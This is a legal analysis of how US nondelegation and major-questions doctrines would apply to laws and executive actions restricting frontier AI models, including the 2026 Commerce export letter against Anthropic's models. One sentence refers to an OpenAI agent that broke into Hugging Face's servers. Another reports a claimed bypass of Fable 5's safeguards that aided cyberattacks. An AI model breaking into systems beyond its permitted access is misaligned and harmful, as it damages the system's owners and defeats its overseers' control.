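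Ilan Wurman replies in *Nondelegation at the Founding* (2021) that people at the time did recognize a limit, even if they argued about where it lay. His evidence includes a 1791 House debate over letting the president choose mail routes. James Madison and others objected that this would violate the Constitution, and the House voted the proposal down. Mortenson and Bagley answer that politicians often call a bill they dislike unconstitutional, and that members had local reasons for wanting to pick the roads themselves. The 1792 postal act doesn't settle the argument, because Congress listed the roads town by town but also left the postmaster general some choice among them.

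Defenders of the nondelegation doctrine can explain many of the early statutes as exceptions. Pensions and patents are benefits, and embargoes and trade with the tribes are close to foreign affairs. The hardest statute to explain is the federal property tax of 1798, which applied to farms and houses inside the states. Congress let tax commissioners revise valuations as seemed "just and equitable". But it had also fixed the total at $2 million and divided it among the states, so the commissioners' job can be described about equally well as fact-finding or policymaking.

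Given the record, the founders seem unlikely to have enforced a test as demanding as Gorsuch's. But the record doesn't show that they would have accepted a statute that governed private conduct within the United States without setting any standard. Even the embargo power was limited. The president could use it only while Congress was not in session, and any embargo expired fifteen days after Congress next met.

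### Three clauses for blocking a model

Suppose Congress wants to let the secretary of commerce keep dangerous models off the market. Here are three invented clauses, each more specific than the last.

> Clause A. The Secretary may prohibit the deployment of any artificial intelligence model.

> Clause B. The Secretary may prohibit the deployment of a frontier model on finding that it poses a significant risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

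> Clause C. The Secretary shall prohibit the deployment of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if the Secretary finds in writing, based on the trials described in section 4, that people with no training in biology are at least twice as likely to complete the steps for making a listed pathogen with the model as with a search engine alone. The order expires after 90 days unless new trials support the same finding.

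Clause A would probably fail even today. As in *Panama Refining*, Congress has named a thing that an official may ban and given no reason for banning it. The Secretary could block every model, none, or only those of companies that had criticized the president, and no court could say that the order departed from the statute. The government's best argument would draw on the rest of the act. If the other sections dealt only with biological weapons, a judge might read the clause as limited to them, since courts try to read statutes in ways that keep them valid. Under *Whitman*, the Secretary could not save the clause by promising in a policy memo to use the power sparingly.

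Adding a number to Clause A would not help much either. A power to prohibit "any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations" covers fewer models but still gives the Secretary no guidance on which of them to block. Kagan's $5 trillion example illustrates the same problem with taxes.

Clause B would almost certainly survive the current test. It sets a policy, preventing catastrophes, and a boundary, the size of the harm. Congress left open how likely the harm must be, but *Whitman* allows that, and "significant risk" of a defined event is at least as informative as "requisite to protect the public health".

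Clause B could well fail the test in Justice Gorsuch's *Gundy* dissent. It leaves the Secretary to decide how likely a catastrophe must be before the risk counts as "significant", which is a question of value as much as of fact. Gorsuch would probably call that the central policy judgment. The government would answer that Congress had chosen the policy and left the Secretary only a detail. That answer might persuade some judges, but if the Court rejected it, much of the Clean Air Act could be struck down for the same reason. That risk to existing law helps explain why the Court has been slow to adopt his test.

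Clause C should pass both. Congress has specified the danger and the comparison, and the word "shall" means the Secretary must act once the trials produce the result. The Secretary's role resembles that of the secretary of war with the Brooklyn Bridge. A lab could still dispute how officials ran the trials, but that would be a dispute about facts.

The time limit contributes little to that result, since limiting a power to 90 days does not give it a standard. The limit is useful because it forces officials to reconsider.

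Clause C also has a serious drawback because it covers only dangers from pathogens. The Secretary could not use it against a model like the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face's servers. Congress would need another clause for cyberattacks, another for loss of control, and amendments whenever the trials went out of date. To guard against a future Court, a drafter could combine the two approaches, with specific triggers for known dangers and a broader power like Clause B for the rest. If Congress wrote these as separate sections, the specific triggers could survive even if the Court later adopted the *Gundy* dissent and struck down the broader power.

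### Where the doctrine stops

The nondelegation doctrine limits what Congress may delegate. It does not require Congress to act on AI, so a court cannot use it to order a vote on open weights or to punish years of inaction. Torti (2026), in *Justice Gorsuch's Slaughter Opinion is a Direct Threat to Congress*, urges Congress itself to provide a remedy by asserting its full authority over the federal bureaucracy.

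The federal doctrine also does not govern how states divide their own powers. New York's legislature let a state office write rules under the RAISE Act, and anyone challenging that delegation as too broad would have to rely on New York's constitution.

The doctrine does not cover a company's choices about its own product either. A lab that trains a model or publishes its weights is doing what any business may do when no law forbids it. Congress has not given the lab any power, so there is no delegation for a court to strike down, however many people the decision affects. The doctrine would apply if a statute made one lab's safety rules binding on its competitors, because Congress would then have given a private company power over others.

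## When does an agency need clear words from Congress?

A company that receives an order under an old statute can argue that Congress never granted the power to issue it, and may not need to argue that the Constitution forbids Congress to grant such a power. The major questions doctrine strengthens the argument that Congress never granted the power. Under it, US courts will not read a statute as giving the executive a power of vast economic or political significance unless Congress clearly said so.

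Congress can repair a loss under this doctrine more easily than a loss under the nondelegation doctrine. When an official loses on a major question, the statute stays in force and Congress can grant the disputed power in plain words, whereas a statute that lacks an intelligible principle requires Congress to supply more guidance or make the decision itself. For example, the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no authority over tobacco products, and Congress granted that authority in 2009.

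Justice Brett Kavanaugh's dissent in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case about tariffs, describes when the major questions doctrine applies. The executive must be relying on a statute's general wording to exercise a specific power of major economic and political significance. The statute does not mention that power, but its general wording covers it, so the government would win an ordinary case. If the wording did not cover the power, the government would lose even without the doctrine.

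### From cigarettes to student loans

The government lost all five of these cases.

| Case | Words of the statute | Power claimed | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) | "Drugs", including articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body" | Regulating tobacco products | The tobacco industry |
| *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021) | Regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of communicable diseases | Halting evictions during the Covid-19 pandemic | Nearly $50 billion |
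| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | "Safe and healthful working conditions" | A vaccine mandate for workers | 84 million people |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | "Best system of emission reduction" | Moving the country's power supply away from coal | Billions of dollars in compliance costs |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | Power to "waive or modify" student aid provisions | Canceling student debt | $430 billion |

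In each case, the government's reading fit the statute's words reasonably well. Nicotine does affect the body, and closing coal plants does reduce emissions. But the justices looked beyond the words for reasons to doubt that Congress had meant to grant so much power. In the tobacco case, the FDA had repeatedly said it had no jurisdiction over tobacco. In the eviction case, a public health agency was regulating landlords.

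The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had never adopted a broad public health measure of that kind in its half century. In *West Virginia*, the first case in which a majority used the doctrine's name, the Environmental Protection Agency relied on a little-used provision, and Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar program. In *Nebraska*, the Court rejected the government's argument that judges should read an emergency statute generously.

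Justices Neil Gorsuch and Kavanaugh draw the same four questions from these cases. Is the executive using an old statute for a new purpose? How have officials read the statute in the past? Does the action fall outside the agency's usual expertise? Is the wording indirect, or placed in a minor provision? Both justices reject a "magic words" test, so Congress does not have to name the exact power.

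General wording in a statute can be enough to authorize a major program. In *Biden v. Missouri*, decided the same day it blocked the OSHA mandate, the Court allowed another vaccine mandate, which covered millions of health workers. The health department had relied on a general power to set safety requirements for medical facilities, and no provision mentioned vaccines. The Court stressed that states commonly required health workers to be vaccinated and that the federal government already imposed other precautions on them. Kavanaugh calls that mandate "undoubtedly major", so a program's size alone does not make it unlawful.

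Until 2024, another rule often favored agencies. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), when a statute was silent or ambiguous, courts accepted any reasonable reading by the agency in charge of it. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, and Congress may expressly leave a choice to the agency. In an ordinary case, neither the agency nor its challenger now starts with an advantage, but in a major questions case the agency must show that Congress clearly authorized its action.

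### *Learning Resources v. Trump*

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad after declaring a national emergency. One of the many powers it grants is to "regulate ... importation" of foreign property. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and imposed tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. He changed the rates often, and those on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. The government collected more than $200 billion, according to law professor Ronald Levin's essay *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* in The Regulatory Review.

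Small businesses and twelve states sued, and on February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the main opinion. Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined all of it, and Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson joined everything except the passages on the major questions doctrine. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that only the parts a majority joined are binding.

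Those parts start from the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to tax. A tariff is a tax on imports, and the government conceded that a president has no power of his own to impose one in peacetime. It therefore had to rely on the word "regulate" in IEEPA. The government could not identify any statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for example, may regulate the trading of securities but may not tax it. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so reading "regulate" to include taxing would have made the act partly unconstitutional.

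Kagan points out that the provision's nine verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", and eleven objects, such as "importation" and "transfer", combine into 99 possible actions. Apart from the one in dispute, none of them raises revenue.

Kavanaugh, with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, thought it odd that under this reading a president could block all imports from China but could not charge one dollar on any of them. The majority answered that a tax differs from a ban in kind, not only in degree. It did not decide how far the power to regulate imports otherwise extends.

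The dissent's historical argument is stronger. President Nixon put a 10 percent tariff on most imports in 1971, and an appeals court upheld it under an earlier statute that also used the words "regulate ... importation". In 1976 the Supreme Court let President Ford charge fees on imported oil under a power to "adjust the imports". Congress wrote "regulate ... importation" into IEEPA a year later, when both episodes were recent. The majority replied that one limited ruling from a specialized appeals court had not settled the meaning of the phrase, and that the oil statute had broader wording and mentioned duties in nearby text.

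The six justices who agreed on this reading of the statute disagree about what kind of reasoning supports it. Kagan calls it ordinary interpretation, which she thinks is enough to decide the case. Gorsuch says that she and her colleagues have all but applied the major questions doctrine. Kagan replies in a footnote that he has not persuaded her to accept the doctrine.

### Emergencies, foreign affairs and the president

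In the part that only Gorsuch and Barrett joined, Roberts required clear authorization from Congress and found none. No president had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost fifty years. When Congress does let presidents set tariffs, it uses words like "duty" and imposes limits, such as a 15 percent cap for 150 days. The government itself had said the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion and support trade deals worth $15 trillion, far more than was at stake in any earlier major questions case.

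Roberts refused to exempt emergency statutes. He quoted Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and noted that the first IEEPA emergency, declared over the Iranian hostage crisis, is still in force. To end an emergency against a president's wishes, Congress needs enough votes to override a veto. Kavanaugh answered that either house can refuse to fund the president's measures. He also thought that in 1977 Congress deliberately kept this broad power for unforeseeable crises while tightening other emergency powers.

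Kagan's opinion does not address an emergency exception, so Roberts had only three votes on that point in this case. But the majority in *Nebraska* had already rejected much the same argument about the student loan statute, and that precedent still stands.

The justices disagreed more about foreign affairs. Roberts would not exempt tariffs from the doctrine, because the Constitution gives the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone, but he left open whether to exempt other powers. Gorsuch would relax the doctrine where the president has his own constitutional authority, such as his authority as commander in chief. Kavanaugh would exempt all of foreign affairs, because Congress often deliberately gives presidents wide discretion in that field. His main example is *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), in which the Court let the government detain an American who had fought with the Taliban. The statute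 authorized "necessary and appropriate force" but did not mention detention.

Kavanaugh also counted three justices who would apply the doctrine to foreign affairs, three who would not, and three, Kagan's group, who do not recognize it at all. On that count, six would not use it in a foreign affairs case, and he describes the question as at least open. A challenger could still win such a case, as the importers did, by persuading Kagan's group that the ordinary meaning of the statute excludes the power.

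The case also involved a president acting under his own name, whereas agencies or cabinet officers had taken the disputed action in the earlier cases. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett applied the doctrine to the president in full. Gorsuch argued that presidents want more power at least as much as agency officials do, although he agreed with Kavanaugh that tariffs fall within a president's expertise. Kavanaugh's proposed exemption depends on the subject matter rather than on whether the president or an agency acts. Kagan's group held the president only to the ordinary meaning of the statute. So no majority held that a president needs clearer words than ordinary interpretation requires.

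### What kind of rule is it?

Gorsuch sees the doctrine as protecting Congress's lawmaking power under Article I. It works like a mild nondelegation rule, because Congress may be free to grant the power but has to do so expressly. He compares officials to agents who act for someone else, and traces the idea to English and early American courts. In 1786, for example, an English court ruled against a company of knife makers that had seized a man's badly made forks. Parliament had let the company regulate its members, but had not expressly allowed it to take their goods.

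On another account, the doctrine is a presumption about how Congress behaves. Legislators normally keep the biggest choices for themselves, so a judge should doubt that they delegated one in vague language. *West Virginia* and Kavanaugh both rely on this idea as well as on the separation of powers. Kavanaugh's foreign affairs exemption follows partly from this presumption, which should not apply where Congress behaves differently.

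Barrett treats the doctrine as part of reading any text in context. In an earlier opinion she imagined a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes the children to an amusement park for two days and puts them up in a hotel. The parent's words cover the trip, but most people would say the babysitter had gone too far. Gorsuch thinks the example proves his point. He argues that the same trip might have been fine if one parent had left the children with the other, so the difference is that the babysitter was using someone else's authority. Barrett replies that context includes the Constitution, and that she objects only to a rule that makes judges reject the most natural reading of a statute.

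The difference would decide a close case. Suppose a 1970 statute lets the secretary of transportation "take any action necessary for the safety of interstate trucking". After a series of fatal crashes, the secretary bans heavy trucks from interstate highways at night, at a cost of $50 billion a year. Earlier secretaries had relied on the same words to limit drivers' hours and close roads in storms. On an ordinary reading, the statute just barely covers the ban.

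Gorsuch would probably strike down the ban, because "any action" is broad but does not specifically allow the secretary to shut down an industry every night. Barrett could uphold it. She would consider the size of the decision when working out the statute's most natural meaning, but if that meaning covered the ban, she would not demand anything more. A judge who relied on a presumption about Congress would look at how it usually legislates on trucking. The ban would fail if Congress had always set curfews itself, but would probably survive if Congress had regularly left such choices to the secretary.

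If the ban applied only to trucks arriving from Mexico, Kavanaugh might call it a foreign affairs case and uphold it on the ordinary reading. Gorsuch would ask whether the president has his own constitutional power over cross-border trucking. Since the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, he would probably still insist on clear words.

### Criticisms and replies

Critics object that nobody can measure "major". The Court has never set a figure, and its examples mix compliance costs, canceled debts and numbers of people. The four questions do not settle the matter either. When Gorsuch and Kavanaugh applied them to the tariffs, Kavanaugh found that all four answers favored the president, while Gorsuch found that three counted against him.

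Gorsuch replies that the questions are useful clues and that the real issue is whether Congress clearly granted the power. This does not supply a threshold. He also quotes an English judgment of 1765 that suggests a better answer, that the law should be "clear in proportion as the power is exorbitant". On this sliding scale, a court would not need to decide when a question becomes major. But it would still have to judge how large the power is and how clear the words are, so officials and companies would often struggle to predict the outcome.

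Another objection is that the doctrine moves power from elected officials to judges. Kagan wrote in her *West Virginia* dissent that the Court had appointed itself "the decisionmaker on climate policy". Barrett similarly asks of Gorsuch's stronger version what entitles judges to get in the way if the Constitution allows Congress to grant a power.

Gorsuch calls the doctrine "pro-Congress". He argues that officials have every reason to stretch loose wording, and that the president's veto makes it hard for Congress to take back a power once a court has let officials claim it. He adds that courts already demand clear wording in other areas, such as before applying a law to past conduct, and that the doctrine's critics have applied some of those rules themselves.

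His point about vetoes is his best, because it shows that one kind of mistake is harder to correct than the other. If a court wrongly grants an agency a power, opponents who want Congress to remove it usually have to overcome a veto from a president who wants to keep it. Supporters of a power that a court wrongly denied can ask Congress for a new statute without facing that obstacle. But this comparison assumes that Congress can pass laws. The FDA waited nine years for its authority over tobacco, and an agency facing a fast-moving danger could wait just as long.

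Levin doubts that the doctrine still matters much. He sees no sign in the tariff case that Roberts or Gorsuch would have voted differently without it, and he describes Barrett's support as "nominal at best". He is right that the Court would probably have struck down the tariffs anyway. But Barrett did join an opinion requiring clear authorization, and Kavanaugh, who dissented, calls himself a strong proponent of the doctrine. With Roberts, Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito, that makes six justices who have accepted some version of it in domestic cases. A better test of Levin's prediction would be a case about a domestic program that the ordinary reading of a statute supports.

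### Rules, orders and lawsuits

The doctrine applies to orders as well as formal regulations. The eviction ban was an agency order, and the tariffs came in executive orders. None of the leading modern cases was an ordinary enforcement suit against one company, but the reasoning should extend to such suits, since an agency that lacks a power cannot gain it by suing instead of writing a rule. Gorsuch's older examples include actions against single companies, such as a 1939 case in which the Court refused to let the National Labor Relations Board make an employer take back workers who had broken the law.

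Companies have had less success with the argument in recent enforcement cases. In 2023 and 2024, federal trial judges rejected it in the SEC's suits against two cryptocurrency businesses, Terraform Labs and Coinbase. They did not think the agency was claiming a transformative new power, or that cryptocurrency was as important to the economy as energy or tobacco. A suit against one company will rarely look major by itself. The defense would be stronger if a single order in effect set policy for a whole industry.

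## Can the US government block a model without a new law?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, and within hours two of the most capable AI models in the world were offline for everyone. There was no federal law on frontier models, so the department relied on a 2018 export statute. Lawyers disagree about whether the statute covers this use.

### From the June order to the December deadlines

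The administration began with agreements. In May the Commerce Department announced that it would test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. A lab could show the government a model for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners", whom the lab and officials could choose together. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. Under the order's own terms, nothing in the part on the framework authorized "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting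 requirement".

Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, by which the Commerce Department tells one company that it now needs an export license, without making a public rule. The letter covered Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company needed a license before any foreign person could use them, anywhere in the world, and that included its own foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On paper, American users were unaffected. But Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, as Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains, so it switched both models off for everyone. (Rozenshtein is a law professor whom Lawfare has since listed as a member of Anthropic's staff.)

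The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards that would help with serious cyberattacks, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the weakness was narrow, minor, already known to the government and common to other public models. Outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate without the government's evaluation.

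On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the restriction on Mythos 5 for certain "trusted partners" and for Anthropic's foreign staff, but did not change Fable 5's status. The department withdrew the restriction on June 30, after two and a half weeks of negotiation, though S&P Global (2026) calls the result a partial reversal.

OpenAI had meanwhile planned an open launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. On June 26 it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked for this. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes both events.

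An official told Axios that the voluntary framework was ready by the August deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The White House reviewed it with companies on August 4 and decided not to publish it, even though the executive order had classified only the test and the threshold. According to the Chinese business report *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), advisers told the companies at that meeting that the testing would not cover open-weights models for now. The framework was still secret on September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

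Since then the administration has relied on voluntary pledges from AI companies. At the end of September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a joint commitment to internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The first deadlines were announced on December 3. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to hire an outside auditor by December 31 and have minimum standards for its safety controls by January 31, but that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

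### Is using a model an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses for exports of goods, software and technology. An export can be a shipment or transmission out of the country, or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which lawyers call a deemed export. If a chip company in San Jose shows controlled designs to a Canadian engineer who has no green card, the law treats that as an export to Canada.

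Commerce gave two grounds for its letter, according to Mayer Brown. The first is that the act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is a regulation under the act that lets the department require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. That risk is a reasonable basis for stopping exports to China and Russia, but a strange one for a license requirement that also covers civilians in Portugal.

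A court would have to decide what leaves the country when that dentist types a question into Fable 5. The weights are the part of a model that most resembles ordinary controlled technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers. A control on weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein points out that some of them might be needed to fix the problem.

The answers do leave the country. Export regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and some answers about cyberattacks might fit that definition, but harmless answers such as dinner recipes do not. To justify banning every answer, the government would therefore also have to argue that the lab's filters are too weak to block the dangerous ones. This is what Anthropic and the government disagreed about.

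The remaining possibility is that access itself is an export. But in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department told companies that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code behind it, was not an export. Those opinions were still on its website when Mayer Brown wrote at the end of June. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators think the department lacks this power today.

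That inference is reasonable but not very strong. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that already exists, and courts are wary of using what one house did in 2026 to interpret what Congress enacted in 2018. The opinions are better evidence, because an agency now has to persuade judges of its reading, and it is less persuasive if it has changed its position without explanation.

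Commerce issued a new rule on remote access in November, but it concerns chips rather than models. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows that the center will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other listed countries. The license covers the hardware, which crosses a border, so the rule does not depend on treating a chatbot session as an export. The rule also removed an entry from the control list that had covered some model weights. The department can still send a letter about an item that is not on the list, but it now has no published rule aimed at models.

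Export law is weakest when a lab publishes a model's weights, the one case where a mistake can't be undone. The regulations don't cover technology that its owner has already published, so Commerce can't require a license once anyone can download the weights. Commerce might try to block the release beforehand, but the lab would then object on free-speech grounds as well as statutory ones.

### What courts and Congress could do about the letter

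A company that objects to an agency's decision usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or badly explained. But the 2018 export act exempts the Commerce Department's work under it from such review. Anthropic therefore could not have won by showing that Commerce had ignored evidence or had treated Fable 5 more harshly than a rival with the same weakness.

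A company can still argue that the order violates the Constitution, for example because officials issued it to punish criticism, or that officials acted wholly outside the statute. The Supreme Court compared the second kind of claim to "a Hail Mary pass" in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), since a challenger generally has to show that the agency did something a statute specifically forbids. A lab could also ignore the letter and defend itself if prosecuted, but a willful violation carries up to 20 years in prison, so few executives would take that risk.

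A challenger might have a more definite argument about the process Commerce used to choose the two models. On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had gone through the interagency and public notice process that the act requires before it identifies an emerging technology, and if not, why it thought it could skip that process. The act lets the department impose an interim control by informing a single company. Commerce could argue that this power would be useless in an emergency if months of consultation had to come first. A challenger would reply that the power applies only to technologies the department has already identified through the required process.

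One customer, Legion LegalTech, did sue. The startup has employees in Canada and had built its product on Fable 5, and on June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the export act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). A week later Commerce withdrew the restriction, which gave the government a new defense, because courts normally dismiss a case once there is nothing left to order. They make an exception for short-lived actions that are likely to affect the same plaintiff again, but Legion would have to show that another restriction was more than a possibility.

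It is hard to predict how a judge would treat the national security argument, as Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon shows. In February the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found that the label was retaliation for public criticism and not a response to a credible threat (Law360, *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). In September a divided appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's security reasons for excluding Anthropic's models from its supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). The judges disagreed on how closely to examine the government's security reasons even though these cases concern what the government buys, where officials have more freedom than when they restrict what a company sells to others.

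Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department responsible for export controls. In July, he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not have to, S&P Global reports. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licenses. An application to export a machine tool therefore gets a wider review than the decision to require a license for a frontier model did.

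Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and that another office at Commerce does such evaluations. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should be examining the bureau's policies before funding more enforcement. The hearing put useful facts on the record, but a hearing cannot lift an order. Commerce had already withdrawn the restriction by then.

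### How a court might apply the major questions doctrine

If Commerce sent the same letter to another lab, and the lab sued and overcame the obstacles to judicial review, its lawyers would invoke the major questions doctrine.

The directive's novelty would help the lab. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that is-informed letters are fairly common but usually concern semiconductor exports to particular customers in China. Applying one to every foreigner worldwide was unprecedented. The government would reply that Congress wrote the provision on emerging technologies to cover things that had not been controlled before, and that Commerce listed artificial intelligence in 2018 when it asked the public which technologies might qualify. That is a good answer to the charge that nobody could have foreseen export controls on AI, but it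 does less to explain why using a model should count as exporting it.

The economic stakes depend on whether a judge considers only the order or the full power Commerce claims. The order affected two models from one company for less than three weeks, and trial judges in the cryptocurrency cases were not persuaded by defendants who argued that a single enforcement action raised a major question. But if giving access to a model counts as an export, Commerce could send a similar letter to any lab at any time. Mayer Brown warns that the same reasoning could extend to other cloud software that finds security flaws. The lab would ask the court to consider that wider power, and the Supreme Court's precedents support doing so. In the tariff case, the justices considered what a president could do with the claimed authority, not just the rates then in force.

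Anthropic's strongest argument is that Congress gave the Commerce Department control over exports, but the department's letter also cut off a user in Ohio. The government can reply that it never ordered this and that Anthropic chose to turn the models off because it had no system for checking nationality. That reply was reasonable the first time, but if Commerce sends a second letter knowing that Anthropic has no other way to comply, it is in practice deciding whether Americans may use an American product. Anthropic's argument would weaken once labs can check users' nationality, because they could then comply largely without cutting off Americans.

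National security is the government's strongest argument. If a court treated the letter as a foreign affairs matter, perhaps only three Supreme Court justices would require especially clear authorization from Congress, going by Justice Kavanaugh's count in the tariff case.

The lab could still win on an ordinary reading of the statute, which is where this order looks weakest. Such a reading was enough for Justice Kagan and her two colleagues in the tariff case. The act refers to sending an item abroad or releasing "technology or source code". A person who reads a model's answer receives neither the weights nor the code, just as someone who uses a search engine does not receive the search engine itself.

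A court that reached the question would probably uphold a license requirement for sending a frontier model's weights abroad, and perhaps for letting foreign employees handle them. It would more likely than not reject a ban on all foreign use of the model. The main reason it might not is that judges readily defer to the government when it says it has seen a threat they haven't.

### Defense production and economic emergencies

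Officials have considered other old statutes. A 2024 Institute for Law & AI survey of existing powers over frontier models listed the Defense Production Act and IEEPA, the emergency powers act behind the 2025 tariffs, among the candidates. The survey predates the tariff ruling and the Anthropic letter, so it records what lawyers thought might be possible before anyone had tried to take a model off the market.

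The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president require companies to fill government orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. President Biden's 2023 reporting requirement for AI developers relied on the act, but requiring information is a much weaker power than blocking a product. The best argument for a broader reading is that the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power during the Covid-19 pandemic to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country. An official might likewise reserve a model that is good at finding software flaws for people who defend power grids and hospitals.

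But the act is about securing supplies the country needs. Before a president may use the allocation power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. A model's capacity can be scarce when chips are short, but an order to withdraw a model because it is dangerous would not rest on scarcity, and a judge would probably see it as a use Congress did not write the act for. Most of the act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them.

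IEEPA fits a ban better because it lets the president "block" and "prohibit" transactions, and the tariff ruling did not affect those powers. But it requires both a threat from abroad and a transaction that involves a foreign interest, so it might support cutting off Chinese customers but offers little basis for stopping a lab's sales to Americans. It also exempts "information or informational materials" from the president's control, with some exceptions. Judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they stopped the first Trump administration from banning TikTok. A lab would argue that a chatbot's answers are literally information, while the government would argue that a working cyberweapon is not protected just because it consists of text.

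Criminal law is no substitute for authority over a model's release. The June executive order directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but a prosecution comes after the break-in.

### Clearance by request

The Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute, argues that these steps add up to a licensing system that Congress never authorized. Officials set a secret standard, decide who gets early access and tell companies when they may release a model to the public. The institute sees the Anthropic letter as a threat to everyone else and calls it a "stark contradiction" of the executive order's promise not to require licenses.

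The disclaimer is not a legal guarantee. It covers only the section of the order that created the voluntary framework, and another section preserves whatever authority agencies already have. By its own terms, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

The administration responds that the framework is voluntary, and this claim has some merit. No statute or published rule makes a lab submit a model, and the framework leaves out open-weight models, whereas a true licensing system would require every model to wait for approval. The administration also favors voluntary arrangements on principle. Trump has praised labs for "tremendous self-policing", and Kessler told the House that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

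Kessler weakened that answer at the same hearing. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next lab come forward. Kessler replied that labs were now aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model whose developer stays outside the executive order's process. A lab that hears this from the official who can send the letter will not regard the framework as optional. It is harder to say how much the threat influenced OpenAI. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the limited preview "bad news" and made clear that the company had planned an open launch, so the request did change OpenAI's actions. But OpenAI might have agreed to a twelve-day delay without the threat, to keep on good terms with a government that is also a customer.

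For a closed model with strong hacking abilities, then, the arrangement works much like a license, but it lacks the published standard, decision deadline, written reasons for refusal and appeal process that normally come with one. The choice of trusted partners deserves as much attention as the delay. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly giving one political party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing the other. Nobody has alleged that this happened, but no statute forbids it, and outsiders could not tell if it did happen because the framework is secret.

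Commerce had an alternative to private letters, although Just Security suggests that it may have had none without broader safety rules. According to Mayer Brown, once officials know which technical features worry them, they can publish a temporary category on the export control list, which would apply to every developer. A lab could then find out in advance whether its model was covered, though this would not settle whether remote use is an export.

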